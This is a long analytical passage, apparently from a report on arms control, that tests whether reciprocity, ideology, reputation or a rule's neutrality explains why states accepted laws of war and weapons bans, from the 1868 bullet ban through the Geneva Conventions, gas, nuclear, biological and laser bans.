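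### Prisoners in German camps

Morrow later tested his theory of reciprocity in a book. *Gaming the Laws of War*, Chilton's review of the book, repeats its figures for the Second World War. About 100,000 prisoners from the Western powers died in German camps, or 4% of those held. More than 3 million Soviet prisoners died, or 57%.

Morrow's explanation is reciprocity. Germany and the Western powers had all ratified the prisoner convention, so each side knew what to expect. Each also held some of the other's men. Germany and the Soviet Union had no such shared commitment. In the west, the two sides watched each other closely. In October 1942 Germany chained captured British and Canadian soldiers after learning that British raiders had tied up German prisoners. Britain and Canada chained German prisoners in response, and both sides dropped the practice over the following year.

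The other explanation is ideology. The Nazi leadership planned the war in the east as a war of annihilation against people it considered racially inferior. Before the invasion, the German high command ordered its troops to shoot captured political officers. By February 1942 about two million Soviet prisoners had died, mostly of hunger, disease and cold. In July 1941 the Soviet government had offered, through Sweden, to observe the older Hague rules if Germany did the same, but Germany ignored this chance to establish reciprocity.

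Ideology therefore explains the deaths of Soviet prisoners better than the Soviet Union's failure to ratify does, but it can't easily explain the western camps. Jewish soldiers from the British and American armies mostly survived German captivity, even while Germany was murdering Jews across Europe. The most plausible reason is that Germany feared for its own prisoners in Allied hands. Reciprocity seems to have restrained a government that wanted to kill, but only where it feared losing something it valued.

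The Pacific war is harder to interpret. Chilton notes that the Allies, who had ratified the convention, were less willing to take prisoners there than in Europe. Japan's failure to ratify, its soldiers' refusal to surrender and racial hatred on both sides could each explain this.

### Colonial wars

European armies had also long fought people they considered outside the rules. In *Civilized Barbarism*, MacDonald (2023) compiled 193 cases of colonial war between 1816 and 2003. Three-quarters of the states in these wars targeted civilians, compared with less than a third in wars between states.

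MacDonald gives several reasons. Governments didn't recognise most of their colonial opponents as states, so international law didn't normally cover them. Officials described these opponents as savages who understood only force, and treated whole societies as the enemy. Many opponents fought as guerrillas and got their food from villages, which gave armies a reason to burn those villages. Colonial administrations were weak and left much of the repression to settlers and local allies.

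Guerrilla war endangers civilians whatever the law, so we can't infer from the gap between colonial and other wars how much harm the legal exclusion did by itself. The exclusion also wasn't complete. In *Civilising Violence*, a study of the British Empire, Szabla finds that officials at first invoked or ignored international law as imperial interests required, and that activists increasingly pressed for consistency.

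Still, the neutrality hypothesis would predict the exclusion of colonial wars. The early conventions were roughly neutral among the states that signed them, partly because they left out wars between the most unequal sides. In a colonial war, the empire would have given up far more than its opponents by accepting limits, and it had less reason to fear retaliation.

### What the powers fought over in 1949

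Governments met in Geneva from April to August 1949 to rewrite the conventions. Three of the four resulting treaties updated older rules on the wounded on land, the wounded and shipwrecked at sea, and prisoners of war. The fourth was new and protected civilians in enemy hands, especially those under occupation. It banned hostage-taking, torture, deportation and collective punishment.

The usual account is that shock at Nazi crimes produced these treaties. Van Dijk (2022), in *Preparing for War*, argues from a wide range of archives that the delegates were also trying to shape the wars they expected to fight next. The main disputes, as van Dijk and The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Preparing for War* describe them, were these:

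| Issue | Main supporters of limits | Main opponents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombing and nuclear weapons | Soviet Union | United States, Britain | No limits |
| Civil and colonial wars | Soviet bloc, small European and Latin American states | Britain, France | A short article with no definition of its scope |
| Prisoner status for irregular fighters | France, Soviet Union | Britain | Only for organised resistance movements tied to a state at war |
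| Executing spies and saboteurs under occupation | Supporters of a strong civilian convention | United States, Britain | Allowed for a few grave offences |
| Outside enforcement | Red Cross and other reformers | Soviet Union and Western powers | Left mainly to states |

Governments' plans seem to have mattered more than what their own people had suffered. Britain defended bombing despite the Blitz. France, which Germany had occupied until 1944, accepted a clause that let states withhold protections from security suspects, because it was fighting a rebellion in Indochina. The Soviet Union supported broad protections but resisted letting outsiders visit its prison camps (van Dijk 2019, *The Great Humanitarian*). This is the clash between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman found in arms control.

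Limits on bombing would have taken away the main Western advantage and left the Soviet army's strength on land untouched. The Soviet Union first tested an atomic bomb two weeks after the conference ended, so a nuclear ban at that point would not have taken away any weapon it already had. American delegates used their alliances and the rules of procedure to defeat the proposal. But bombing also had high military value, so we can't use this refusal to tell the two explanations apart.

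The agreement still came close to failing. According to van Dijk, Britain seriously considered walking out over partisans, bombing and the death penalty, and both Britain and the United States considered not signing the civilian convention. The ICRC several times considered dropping that convention to keep the great powers in the talks. Delegates also dropped an explicit ban on "mental torture" and any mention of stateless people. So nearly every state could accept the Conventions partly because negotiators had removed what the most powerful states would not accept.

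### Shame and Common Article 3

Common Article 3, the short article on civil wars that appears in all four conventions, is the hardest case for the neutrality hypothesis. In conflicts "not of an international character", it forbids murder, torture, hostage-taking and execution without a proper trial, and protects everyone who isn't fighting or has stopped. Britain and France, which were trying to hold on to restless colonies, had more to lose from it than almost any other state, yet they accepted it without compensation.

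Mantilla (2020) reconstructed the reasons from archives in several countries. Several small European and Latin American states wanted to cover internal wars, with the Spanish Civil War in mind. Britain and France warned that this would encourage rebellion, but failed to persuade them. The Soviet bloc denounced Britain and France as inhumane. The British and French delegations knew this was hypocritical, since the Soviet Union was suppressing insurgencies of its own, but the conference was attracting publicity and they were nearly alone in their opposition. They asked their capitals for more flexible instructions, took over the drafting and left the scope of the article vague.

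Mantilla calls this pressure "forum isolation" (*Forum Isolation*, 2018), after the embarrassment of standing alone in a public forum. It led the empires to accept the rule but not to apply it. In places like Kenya, Aden and Algeria, they and other governments used the rule's vague wording to claim that they faced "disturbances" or "terrorism" rather than an armed conflict.

If shame was the main force, delegates should have voted differently in a secret ballot. The conference held one on the article at Burma's suggestion, which gives us a small test of this. *The Great Humanitarian* confirms that the Dutch and Canadian delegations supported a Burmese motion to delete the article, and says several others probably did too. How Britain, France and the superpowers voted remains unclear.

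Common Article 3 counts against the simplest version of the neutrality hypothesis because states that expected to lose from the rule accepted it, though they first greatly reduced how much they would lose. The weakened rule was still useful. In 2006 the US Supreme Court relied on it in *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* to hold that even captured members of Al Qaeda had some minimum protections.

Reputation also mattered when governments decided whether to ratify. Mantilla (2017), in *Conforming Instrumentalists*, finds that Britain and the United States joined the Conventions out of both self-interest and pressure to conform. This fits poorly with Morrow's theory that future enemies can learn how a state intends to fight from its decision to ratify, because they learn much less if the state ratified to avoid embarrassment. Chilton therefore warns that, if Morrow is right, coercing reluctant governments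 into treaties would be a mistake.

### The rules on attack in 1977

The 1949 Conventions said little about how armies may attack. The ICRC tried again in the 1950s to set limits on attacks, but a Western group led by the United States and Britain defeated its proposals behind the scenes. Mantilla's *Social Pressure and the Making of Wartime Civilian Protection Rules* quotes a 1965 cable in which the State Department promised to oppose any resolution that would limit American "freedom of action" in Vietnam.

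Decolonisation changed how states voted on the laws of war. In 1968 a human rights conference in Tehran called for new rules by 67 votes to none, with two abstentions. Seán MacBride, the Irish lawyer who organised the resolution, had recruited sponsors from several regions so that opposing it would be too politically damaging for the major powers. By 1970 British officials had concluded that they could no longer avoid a revision of the law. The United States had its own reason to take part, because North Vietnam was denying prisoner-of-war status to captured Americans.

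The talks led to Additional Protocol I, which contains three main rules on attack. Armies must distinguish civilians from fighters, must not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the expected military advantage, and must take precautions. States disagreed over how strict to make these rules. An ICRC draft required attackers to "ensure" that their targets were not civilian, and to hold back if they couldn't. Most states that spoke in the 1974 debate wanted strict rules or outright prohibitions. The British and Americans wanted to require only what was "feasible".

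The Soviet Union publicly took the strict side, but in November 1974 its delegates privately proposed working with the Americans, and the two powers then coordinated their positions. Much of the bargaining took place in a working group that kept no verbatim record, and an American delegate wrote its reports. Egyptian diplomats helped persuade other Third World states. The final text requires attackers to do "everything feasible" to check their targets.

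Mantilla had no access to Soviet archives, and his account of Soviet motives is tentative. He thinks the Soviet delegates realised that strict rules would bind their own army too. If so, the superpowers agreed on rules that favoured neither side because they required relatively little of either. Opinio Juris' *Lawmaking Under Pressure Symposium* (2021) includes a more hopeful reading, in which the ambiguous wording later helped to strengthen the protection of civilians. That could be right, but the governments that agreed to the text in 1977 could not have known it.

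### Who stayed out of Protocol I

Delegates couldn't soften the protocol's other main innovation in the same way. The protocol treats wars against "colonial domination", "alien occupation" and "racist regimes" as international conflicts, and it gives captured guerrillas prisoner status on easier terms. A fighter who can't always distinguish himself from civilians keeps that status if he carries his weapons openly during the fighting and while the enemy can see him deploying beforehand. These rules helped liberation movements against a small group of governments that everyone at the conference could identify.

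Wikipedia's *List of parties to the Geneva Conventions* counts 196 parties to the 1949 Conventions, including every member of the UN, while Protocol I has 175. Of the 21 states outside Protocol I, the United States, Iran and Pakistan signed without ratifying, and Israel, India and Turkey never signed, according to Wikipedia's *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. Four of the world's nine nuclear-armed states are therefore outside the Protocol.

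President Reagan told the Senate in 1987 that the protocol was "fundamentally and irreconcilably flawed" and would give legal protection to terrorists. The United States also disliked the ban on reprisals against civilians and the protection of dams and nuclear plants. But British officials reported privately that senior Americans were less concerned about the rules protecting civilians than about the clause on wars of national liberation, as Mantilla found in the British archives. In the final session, Israel cast the only vote against that clause. Its delegate argued that no government would ever admit to being colonial or racist, so nobody would apply it. India and Turkey have fought separatists for decades, which suggests a similar concern, but the evidence is weaker because their motive is inferred rather than stated.

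Britain and France had also objected, but eventually joined. Britain attached declarations setting out how it understood the difficult articles. France waited until 2001. The text hadn't changed, but France's colonial wars were long over and it was less worried about how the protocol would affect its defences.

This comparison is the best evidence within humanitarian law that neutrality matters. The United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union negotiated both sets of treaties, which covered similar subjects, and the strongest objections were to clauses that favoured one side. Dozens of newly independent states took part only in the 1970s, and their votes put those clauses into the text. But the number of parties is a crude measure of how much a rule restricts states. Protocol II, on civil wars, has only 170 parties, and the United States still hasn't ratified it, although Reagan asked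 the Senate to approve it. Protocol III only adds a new protective emblem, yet it has just 80 parties. That is partly because the emblem was meant to bring Israel's relief society into the Red Cross movement, which made it political, but many governments probably also saw little to gain from joining.

Protocol I also contains many more rules on combat than the 1949 Conventions do, so some states might have stayed out even without the clauses on liberation wars. States can also join without accepting scrutiny. According to the ICRC (2024), only 76 states had accepted the authority of the protocol's fact-finding commission in advance. Russia withdrew its acceptance in 2019, citing the risk that other states would abuse the commission for political purposes (Wikipedia).

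### The rules under strain

Almost every state has joined the Geneva Conventions, but compliance is still unreliable. In August 2024, on the Conventions' 75th anniversary, ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric said that parties to conflicts were disregarding humanitarian law and undermining it to justify violence. The UN Secretary-General's report on 2025 found that the gap between governments' commitments and what civilians experience had "widened further", according to Action on Armed Violence's *UN warns civilian protection in war failing* (2026).

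*Protection of Civilians in Crisis* (Lidén, 2024) describes a crisis in civilian protection but "not a total collapse". The war in Ukraine fits that description. UN investigators have reported systematic torture of Ukrainian prisoners in Russian custody, yet the two sides have exchanged thousands of prisoners. Each side wants its own people back, so reciprocity can keep exchanges going even when it fails to protect prisoners in the camps.

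States have almost stopped joining Protocols I and II. *Progress Report Bringing IHL Home* (2024), from the International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent, called the absence of new parties "a major gap", and only one more state has joined each protocol since then.

The ICRC is now concentrating on building political support for the existing law. In September 2024 it launched an initiative with Brazil, China, France, Jordan, Kazakhstan and South Africa, and planned a high-level meeting for 2026. The initiative asks governments to make respect for humanitarian law a political priority and to work on practical recommendations. It doesn't add to their treaty obligations, so even if many governments join, that would be weak evidence that their armies will behave better.

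## Case histories of weapons bans that included the great powers

A government considering a weapons ban has to guess how useful the weapon will be to itself and to its rivals. Governments often guessed wrong, so the neutrality hypothesis should be judged by what they believed when they decided.

### Explosive and expanding bullets

In 1863 the Russian army developed a bullet to blow up ammunition wagons. It exploded when it hit something hard, and a version from 1867 could also explode inside a human body. Russia offered to give up such bullets if other states did the same, and called a conference in St Petersburg. The resulting 1868 declaration banned explosive or inflammable projectiles weighing less than 400 grams, about the weight of a 30 mm shell.

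These bullets had some military value but were hardly decisive, since an ordinary bullet usually puts a man out of the fight too. Britain, which relied on advanced weapons to make up for its small army, was the reluctant great power. It insisted on limiting the ban to wars between the parties, who renounced the bullets "in case of war among themselves" (Finabel, 2026). Only nineteen states joined, nearly all of them European, so Britain could still use explosive bullets in its colonies.

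Technology has made the details of the ban obsolete. Armies now use tracer rounds, small grenades and exploding rounds for use against equipment, all under 400 grams. But in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, the longer version of their survey, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) find that armies have not commonly used bullets meant to explode inside the body, which the ban was intended to prevent.

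Expanding bullets are a harder test because one great power badly wanted them. In the 1890s British officers found that their new rifle made small wounds that rarely killed at once. A factory at Dum Dum, outside Calcutta, began making bullets that spread on impact and did far more damage. At the Hague conference of 1899 the British delegate, Sir John Ardagh, argued that his army needed them against "savages", who he said would keep charging after two or three hits. Other delegations liked the proposed ban partly because they expected it to hurt mainly Britain.

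Britain opposed the ban on expanding bullets in 1899, as the neutrality hypothesis predicts. By 1907 it had accepted the ban because it had come to worry about its reputation, although some of its officers still wanted the bullets and nobody had offered it anything in return. This looks much like Britain's acceptance of Common Article 3 forty years later, which also counts against the hypothesis. Britain may have given up less than it seems, though. Lena Trabucco, writing for the Hoover Institution, notes that many colonial powers read the ban as covering only wars between European nations, which would still have allowed Britain's main use of the bullets.

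The ban on expanding bullets has held up surprisingly well. Police forces and hunters prefer these bullets, which stop the target more reliably and are less likely to pass through and hit someone else. The United States never joined the ban and denies that it is customary law, yet its forces use the bullets only in narrow cases such as hostage rescue. Armies have therefore given up something useful for over a century without any inspections, though any army that broke the rule could expect its enemy to do the same.

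### Bombing from the air

The 1899 conference also banned dropping projectiles from balloons, but only for five years. Balloons were very inaccurate, and delegates expected a better, steerable airship soon. When states met in 1907 to renew the ban, nearly all the great powers had changed sides. The Dutch government keeps the lists of parties, in Overheid.nl's *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the discharge of projectiles and explosives* for 1899 and Overheid.nl's *Declaration prohibiting the discharge of projectiles and explosives from balloons* (1907) for the renewal:

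| | 1899 ban | 1907 renewal |
|---|---|---|
| France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Russia | Ratified | Did not sign |
| Austria-Hungary | Ratified | Signed only |
| United States | Signed only | Ratified |
| Britain | Did not sign | Ratified |

*Hague Declaration (XIV) on Explosives from Balloons, 1907*, on lagen.nu, reproduces an ICRC note that attributes the great powers' new reluctance to renew the ban to progress in flight between the two conferences. In 1910 the legal writer Arthur Kuhn argued more specifically that France, Germany and Italy had opposed renewal because of the lead each had gained in aeronautics. In Britain, Lord Wolseley had wanted the army to try dropping bombs from balloons in 1899, because better weapons could make up for small numbers. But by 1907 Britain feared that aircraft would threaten its naval supremacy, and it supported the ban.

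This is the best evidence from any weapons ban that relative advantage matters separately from military value. A government that considers only what a weapon adds to its own strength has no reason to seek a ban on it. Britain sought one because it expected bombing to work well for other countries. But Kuhn's explanation doesn't cover Japan and Russia, which also dropped out, or the United States, which joined.

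The 1907 declaration was supposed to last until a third peace conference, which never met, so the declaration is technically still in force. Ethiopia joined it in August 1935. Italy, which had not joined, invaded Ethiopia two months later. The 1907 delegates also added the words "by whatever means" to the ban on attacking undefended towns, so that it would cover aircraft.

An Italian pilot dropped the first bombs from an aeroplane in Libya in 1911, and in the First World War all the main powers bombed cities. German raids killed about 1,400 people in Britain. In 1923 a commission of jurists drafted fuller rules for bombing. A crew could not attack a military target if that meant bombing civilians indiscriminately, but near the front it could bomb a town if the troops there were important enough to justify the danger to civilians. No government adopted these rules. In the 1930s the United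 States proposed abolishing bombers, but this also failed, partly because airliners could carry bombs.

Even so, the Second World War began with some restraint. In September 1939 Britain, France and Germany all accepted an appeal from President Roosevelt not to bomb civilians or unfortified cities. Germany then bombed Warsaw heavily, arguing that the city had defences. Poland could do little in return and managed only one air raid on Germany. Hitler ordered restraint against Britain, which could retaliate. Morrow's theory of reciprocity predicts this difference.

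Scharre and Lamberth trace how the restraint between Britain and Germany broke down:

1. At first Britain attacked German ships but no targets on land.
2. In May 1940 German bombers killed about 1,000 civilians in Rotterdam. Allied newspapers reported 30,000 deaths, and Britain began bombing oil, rail and industrial targets in Germany.
3. Germany raided British industry and airfields, with orders to avoid unnecessary civilian deaths.
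4. On 24 August several German crews lost their way at night and bombed central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and Hitler launched the Blitz.

Lamberth and Scharre conclude that rules which armies can break by accident are hard to keep. That seems right, but the accident in August probably affected the timing of the collapse more than the outcome. British bombers were so inaccurate that they were already hitting German cities indiscriminately. The Royal Air Force had also spent the interwar years preparing to break an enemy's morale. Its chief, Hugh Trenchard, had claimed, apparently without evidence, that bombing's effect on morale was twenty times its material effect.

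### Submarines

States twice considered banning the submarine. Russia proposed a ban at the 1899 Hague conference, when many delegates expected submarines to do little except help small navies defend their coasts, and the conference voted it down. Britain, which had a large surface fleet and depended on imports, stood to benefit from a ban and proposed one at the Washington conference of 1921–22. France and others refused, saying that the problem was how navies had used submarines, not the weapon itself. The powers instead kept the old rule that an attacker must warn a merchant ship and get its crew to safety before sinking it, and they applied that rule to submarines in treaties in 1930 and 1936.

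The First World War had already shown how much a navy could lose by following the rule. Britain armed its merchant ships and told their captains to treat any approaching submarine as hostile, and later to ram submarines on the surface. In 1915 the United States proposed that both sides use submarines against merchant ships only to stop and search them. Germany agreed but Britain refused, partly because it thought submarines couldn't comply in practice. Germany held back for a time after American protests. In early 1917 it began attacking without restriction, hoping to break the stalemate, and the United States entered the war that April.

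Hitler wanted to avoid repeating this and ordered his submarines to obey the rules. But on 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war, a German submarine sank the British passenger liner *Athenia*, killing 112 people. Legro (1994), in *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II*, argues that bad luck was only part of the cause. The evening was clear, the submarine came close enough to see that the liner had no guns, and its captain could safely have waited. But the German submarine service trained its officers to be aggressive and never miss a chance to attack, and hardly taught them the rules. A British submarine that also had strong reasons to torpedo a German liner let it go, which Legro attributes to the Royal Navy's low opinion of submarine war on trade.

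By October 1939 Germany was largely ignoring the rules when it attacked British shipping, and Britain did the same to German shipping from the spring of 1940. Legro's explanation works well for the *Athenia*, because Hitler had such good reasons for restraint. It is less convincing for what came later, because culture and interest then predicted the same behaviour. Germany needed submarines to cut off British trade, while Britain had a surface fleet that could blockade Germany. Interest explains the American case better than culture does. The United States had called unrestricted submarine warfare inhumane in 1915, but ordered it against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

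### Poison gas and the taboo argument

The 1899 gas ban had a loophole that let Germany release chlorine from canisters at Ypres in April 1915. The loophole is a weaker excuse than it sounds, because Germany had already fired 3,000 shells filled with a chemical irritant at British troops in October 1914 and 18,000 tear gas shells at Russian troops in January 1915. Neither attack had any effect. After Ypres, both sides stopped pretending to follow the ban, and they had fired 66 million gas shells by the end of the war. Gas killed about 90,000 people, less than 1% of the war's dead.

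When delegates banned gas shells in 1899, the shells didn't exist yet, and nobody knew how useful they would be. Price and Tannenwald argue in *Norms and Deterrence* that the delegates accepted the ban largely because they thought it unimportant. By 1915 the armies were stuck in trenches, and Germany hoped gas would end the stalemate.

In 1925 states agreed on the Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war but not making or storing them. Many states, including Britain, France and the Soviet Union, declared that they would no longer be bound if an enemy used gas first, so in effect they had promised not to use gas first against each other.

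The promise mostly held in the Second World War, even though Britain, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States each had tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas. Scharre and Lamberth's explanation is that both sides knew by then that gas wouldn't decide the war and that using it would bring retaliation in kind. Even Britain's plans to repel a German invasion relied on explosives to defend the beaches and reserved gas for ports that the enemy had captured. Scharre and Lamberth also credit the simplicity of the rule, citing the economist Thomas Schelling's point that "some gas" raises questions about how much, where and against whom, whereas two enemies can settle on "no gas" without talking.

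The political scientist Richard Price thinks that this leaves out the most important part. In his chapter with Nina Tannenwald, he argues that a taboo set gas apart from other weapons, and that neither its usefulness nor the fear of retaliation can fully explain the taboo. Their main objections are:

- The United States did not gas Japanese soldiers in the caves and tunnels of the Pacific islands, although gas would have worked very well there and Japan posed no threat of retaliation. (Legro notes that Americans killed soldiers in caves with flamethrowers instead.)
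- Armies also refrained from using gas in several later wars against enemies who couldn't reply in kind, such as the French war in Algeria.
- Many military establishments judged gas to be useful, so it wasn't simply a weapon that nobody wanted.
- Fear of retaliation doesn't explain why governments dreaded gas attacks more than firebombing, which they went on to use on a huge scale.

Price traces the taboo to a series of accidents. After the First World War, the chemical industry and the gas warfare departments in Britain and the United States exaggerated the danger of gas to win tariffs and funding. This frightened people into demanding a ban. At the Washington conference of 1921–22, a subcommittee of experts unanimously advised that gas be limited only as explosives might be, by forbidding its use against cities. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, pushed for a total ban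 anyway. Other delegates accepted it because it seemed only to repeat the failed 1899 ban and wouldn't stop anyone from preparing for gas warfare. The treaty never took effect, but its clause on gas became the basis of the 1925 Protocol.

Price also infers from governments' statements that the taboo on gas had grown stronger by the 1980s, since they no longer dared to defend gas itself. In 1915 Germany argued that gas was no crueller than blowing men apart with shells, and an American senator made much the same argument against ratifying the 1925 Protocol. In the 1980s Iraq didn't admit to using gas until the last year of its war with Iran, and even then it said it supported the general rule.

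This explains well why states singled out gas and why their armies prepared so little for it. It explains violations of the rule less well. Italy used gas in Ethiopia, Japan used it in China, and the Syrian government used it against its own people, and none of the victims could reply in kind. Price and Tannenwald argue that the taboo was weaker in wars against peoples whom the attackers considered uncivilised. That may be true, but reciprocity would produce the same pattern. American restraint in the Pacific is more informative because reciprocity can't easily explain it.

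The taboo also complicates the argument from low military value. An army that doesn't train with a weapon or plan around it will find it less useful in war, so some of the low value that generals saw in gas by 1939 probably resulted from the earlier bans.

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 went much further. It banned making and keeping chemical weapons, required states to destroy their entire arsenals, and created an organisation with the power to inspect. By 2022 its inspectors had verified the destruction of 99% of declared stocks. The ban hasn't been perfect, since Syria used gas both before and after joining.

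### Why nuclear weapons escaped a ban

Scharre and Lamberth think that nuclear weapons escaped a ban because no other weapon can match their military value. The case is also a problem for the equal-loss version of the neutrality hypothesis. Several great powers rely heavily on nuclear weapons, so if an equal sacrifice were enough, they should have been able to give them up together.

The test isn't quite fair, though. The 1949 dispute over bombing and nuclear weapons showed that giving up the same weapon isn't always an equal sacrifice, and a nuclear ban would also give states an unusually strong reason to cheat. So the failure to ban nuclear weapons supports the argument from military value but doesn't clearly refute neutrality.

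The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. It is far from neutral, since it allows five states to have nuclear weapons and forbids them to every other member, yet almost every state has joined. India, Pakistan and Israel never did, and North Korea is the only state to have withdrawn. Nine states now have nuclear weapons, fewer than the 25 to 30 that many people once predicted.

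In return, the treaty gives the states without nuclear weapons access to civilian nuclear power, and the five nuclear powers promised to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. A state that gave up the option of a bomb could also hope that its neighbours would do the same. The treaty gave none of those neighbours much advantage over the others, and many of them had little prospect of building a bomb anyway. Still, it shows that a nearly universal agreement can be very unequal if the disadvantaged states have enough to gain.

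States have also shown restraint in using nuclear weapons without any ban. Price and Tannenwald note that the United States had a near monopoly on them for about ten years and didn't use them in crises over Berlin, Korea and Indochina, when retaliation was not its main concern. Most Americans had supported the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The stigma grew later, especially after the arrival of the far more powerful hydrogen bomb. Price and Tannenwald accept that luck, a shortage of bombs and the opinions of allies also mattered. If they are right that stigma played a part too, horror can keep states from using a weapon even when they consider it too useful militarily to give up.

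### Biological weapons

In 1969 the United States gave up its biological weapons programme on its own, having decided that such weapons had little tactical use. Three years later states agreed on the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned developing, making and storing biological weapons. The convention had no inspections. A state that suspected another of cheating could take the matter to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union and the United States both had vetoes.

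The convention required almost nothing new of the United States, which thought biological weapons useless and so had little reason to insist on inspections. While the Soviet Union was joining the convention, it was also building a second generation of these weapons in a huge secret programme that continued into the 1990s. The United States accepted the ban because it didn't want the weapons, and the Soviet Union probably accepted it because nobody could check compliance. So although both joined, they didn't agree about what the weapons were worth.

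After the Soviet programme came to light, negotiators spent much of the 1990s on a protocol that would have added verification. The Bush administration rejected it in 2001. Vaynman and Volpe place modern biotechnology in their dead zone, so they would expect verification to be hard to agree on.

### Undetectable fragments, lasers and the seabed

The CCW's first protocol bans weapons that injure mainly with fragments that X-rays can't detect. The fourth, from 1995, bans lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, and bans transferring them. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law reports 120 parties to the protocol on fragments and 110 to the one on lasers as of July 2024.

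The CCW's ban on weapons that injure with undetectable fragments seems to have changed nothing. Lieber Institute's *How Lessons Learned from the CCW Can Help Guide the Regulation* (2026) praises it as an early and precise rule that engineers could understand and test. The rule is precise, but armies seem to have had no use for such weapons, so their absence is not evidence that the ban worked.

Blinding lasers are a better case for early regulation, because some people did want to build them. Sweden and Switzerland proposed a ban at a Red Cross conference in 1986 and raised it at the UN, but many governments thought the weapons were science fiction. The ICRC then held expert meetings, and in 1994 it published a pamphlet that compared the lasers to the gas that blinded soldiers in the First World War. Human Rights Watch and organisations for the blind joined the campaign. In early 1995 manufacturers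 advertised two laser weapons that could blind people, which made the danger harder to dismiss. That year the US Department of Defense reversed its position, cancelled its research programme and supported a ban.

The ban allows most military uses of lasers. Armies can still use them to measure distances, guide weapons and destroy targets. They can also use "dazzlers", which blind people temporarily and give much the same advantage in a fight. The Pentagon made clear that it wanted to ban only deliberate blinding, not accidental injuries from lasers used for other purposes.

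The campaign against blinding lasers probably did stop a weapon. The United States cancelled a programme, and nobody has fielded the lasers even though many armies have the technology. But armies gave up little, because dazzlers remained legal. The United States also reversed course before the treaty, so the campaign deserves at least as much credit as the law. The Lieber Institute concludes that the ban shaped how the technology developed. That is plausible for a weapon with a good legal substitute, but we can't infer from this case whether an early ban could stop a weapon without one.

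Two treaties from the 1970s required the great powers to give up even less. The Seabed Treaty of 1971 banned nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction from the ocean floor beyond a twelve-mile coastal zone. The Soviet Union had wanted to ban all military installations there, with inspections. The United States refused because it relied on underwater sensors to track submarines and didn't want inspectors near them. The two sides banned only what neither much wanted to do. The 1977 convention on environmental modification banned using the environment as a weapon if the effects would be "widespread, long-lasting or severe". The United States had already renounced this in 1972, and few such techniques existed.

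### What explains success, and for which bans

Scharre and Lamberth sort the reasons bans succeed into desirability and feasibility. Desirability depends on a weapon's military value weighed against how horrible it seems, which they take to include any danger to the political order or to stability between rivals. Feasibility depends on whether the ban draws a clear line, whether compliance can be verified, how many states are needed, and whether armies can comply in practice. They add that earlier bans make later ones on similar weapons easier. They built their list on work by the law scholars Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof, who also consider a weapon's effectiveness arguably the most important factor.

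The criteria fit the cases in this section well, but Scharre and Lamberth drew them from many of the same cases. Their summary table lists 44 attempts at control, from ancient rules against poisoned arrows to the ban on cluster munitions. We can't learn from a list of attempts why states never tried to ban machine guns, for example. Scharre and Lamberth also count an agreement as a success if states held back, whether or not they would have done so anyway, so the ban on weapons on the moon counts as a success just as the ban on chemical weapons does.

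The finding that total bans work better than partial limits is especially open to this objection. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that states might have controlled aircraft and submarines if they had banned them completely instead of regulating their use. But governments could have banned submarines in 1899 and 1921–22, and bombers in the 1930s, and they refused because they wanted these weapons. They accepted total bans mostly on weapons they could do without, which may be why those bans held up better. Clear lines probably still help, as the non-use of gas in the Second World War suggests, but these cases can't show how much.

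Downs and colleagues' objection about compliance applies here too, so the only informative bans are the few that made states give up something they valued. The Chemical Weapons Convention had inspectors. The threat of retaliation backed the great powers' restraint in using gas against each other in the Second World War. The Biological Weapons Convention had neither inspectors nor a threat of retaliation, and the one superpower that wanted the weapons cheated. This pattern is roughly what Downs and colleagues would expect. The ban on expanding bullets is the main exception, because armies kept it without inspectors even though the bullets work better, although an enemy could have retaliated in that case too.

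Among weapons of roughly similar military value, a ban's neutrality predicts fairly well whether states will accept it. Britain and its rivals swapped positions on bombing as their expectations changed, and Britain opposed a ban on expanding bullets, which other states favoured, because the ban would hurt it. But Britain later gave way on the bullets, and most states accepted a very unequal nuclear treaty. Adequate compensation or concern for their reputation can lead states to accept a disadvantage.

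### Do early bans help even when they fail?

Many of these bans came before armies had used the weapon much, or at all. The usual argument for acting early is that armies don't yet depend on the weapon. Trabucco concludes for the Hoover Institution that efforts to ban a weapon usually collapse once it becomes central to military power. But at an early stage nobody can say how useful the weapon will be, so some states may prefer to keep the option of using it. Those that do agree to a ban may write rules that miss how armies end up using the weapon, as happened with gas canisters.

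Campaigners also have a harder time early on because there are no victims to shock the public. At The Hague in 1899, the American delegate, Admiral Alfred Thayer Mahan, argued that nobody could yet prove gas shells to be unusually cruel. Campaigners can make up for this by comparing the new weapon to one that people already hate, as the ICRC did when it compared lasers to gas.

It isn't clear how much shock matters, though. The bombing of Guernica in 1937 horrified people around the world, and in 1938 the League of Nations unanimously condemned the bombing of civilians. Neither stopped the bombing of cities in the Second World War. Campaigners won a ban on blinding lasers even though the weapons had hardly any victims. Shock seems to help when a weapon has modest military value, but to achieve little when governments think they need it to win.

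Some scholars go further and argue that early rules are useful even when they fail, because later negotiators can build on them. They point to three examples:

- The 1868 ban on explosive bullets gave delegates in 1899 a precedent against expanding bullets, and later one against undetectable fragments.
- The failed gas ban of 1899 led to the 1925 Protocol and, much later, to the Chemical Weapons Convention.
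- The 1923 rules on bombing never took effect, but the League of Nations cited them in the 1930s and a Tokyo court treated them as customary law in 1963. States finally agreed on binding rules for attacks from the air in 1977.

Gas is the most convincing example of an earlier ban helping a later one, because we know how it helped. Delegates in 1921–22 accepted a total ban partly because they thought they were only restating the old one, and Price and Tannenwald doubt that they would have agreed otherwise. The link between the two bans on bullets is also fairly direct. In 1899 the chairman of the commission on expanding bullets answered British objections by pointing out that Britain had approved similar language in 1868.

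The link between early rules and later law is much weaker for bombing. More than fifty years passed between the 1923 rules and Additional Protocol I. The bombing of cities across Europe and Asia in that period, and later the votes of newly independent states, did a lot to put the protection of civilians back on the agenda. The older rules may have given the drafters some useful language, but states would very likely have regulated bombing without them.

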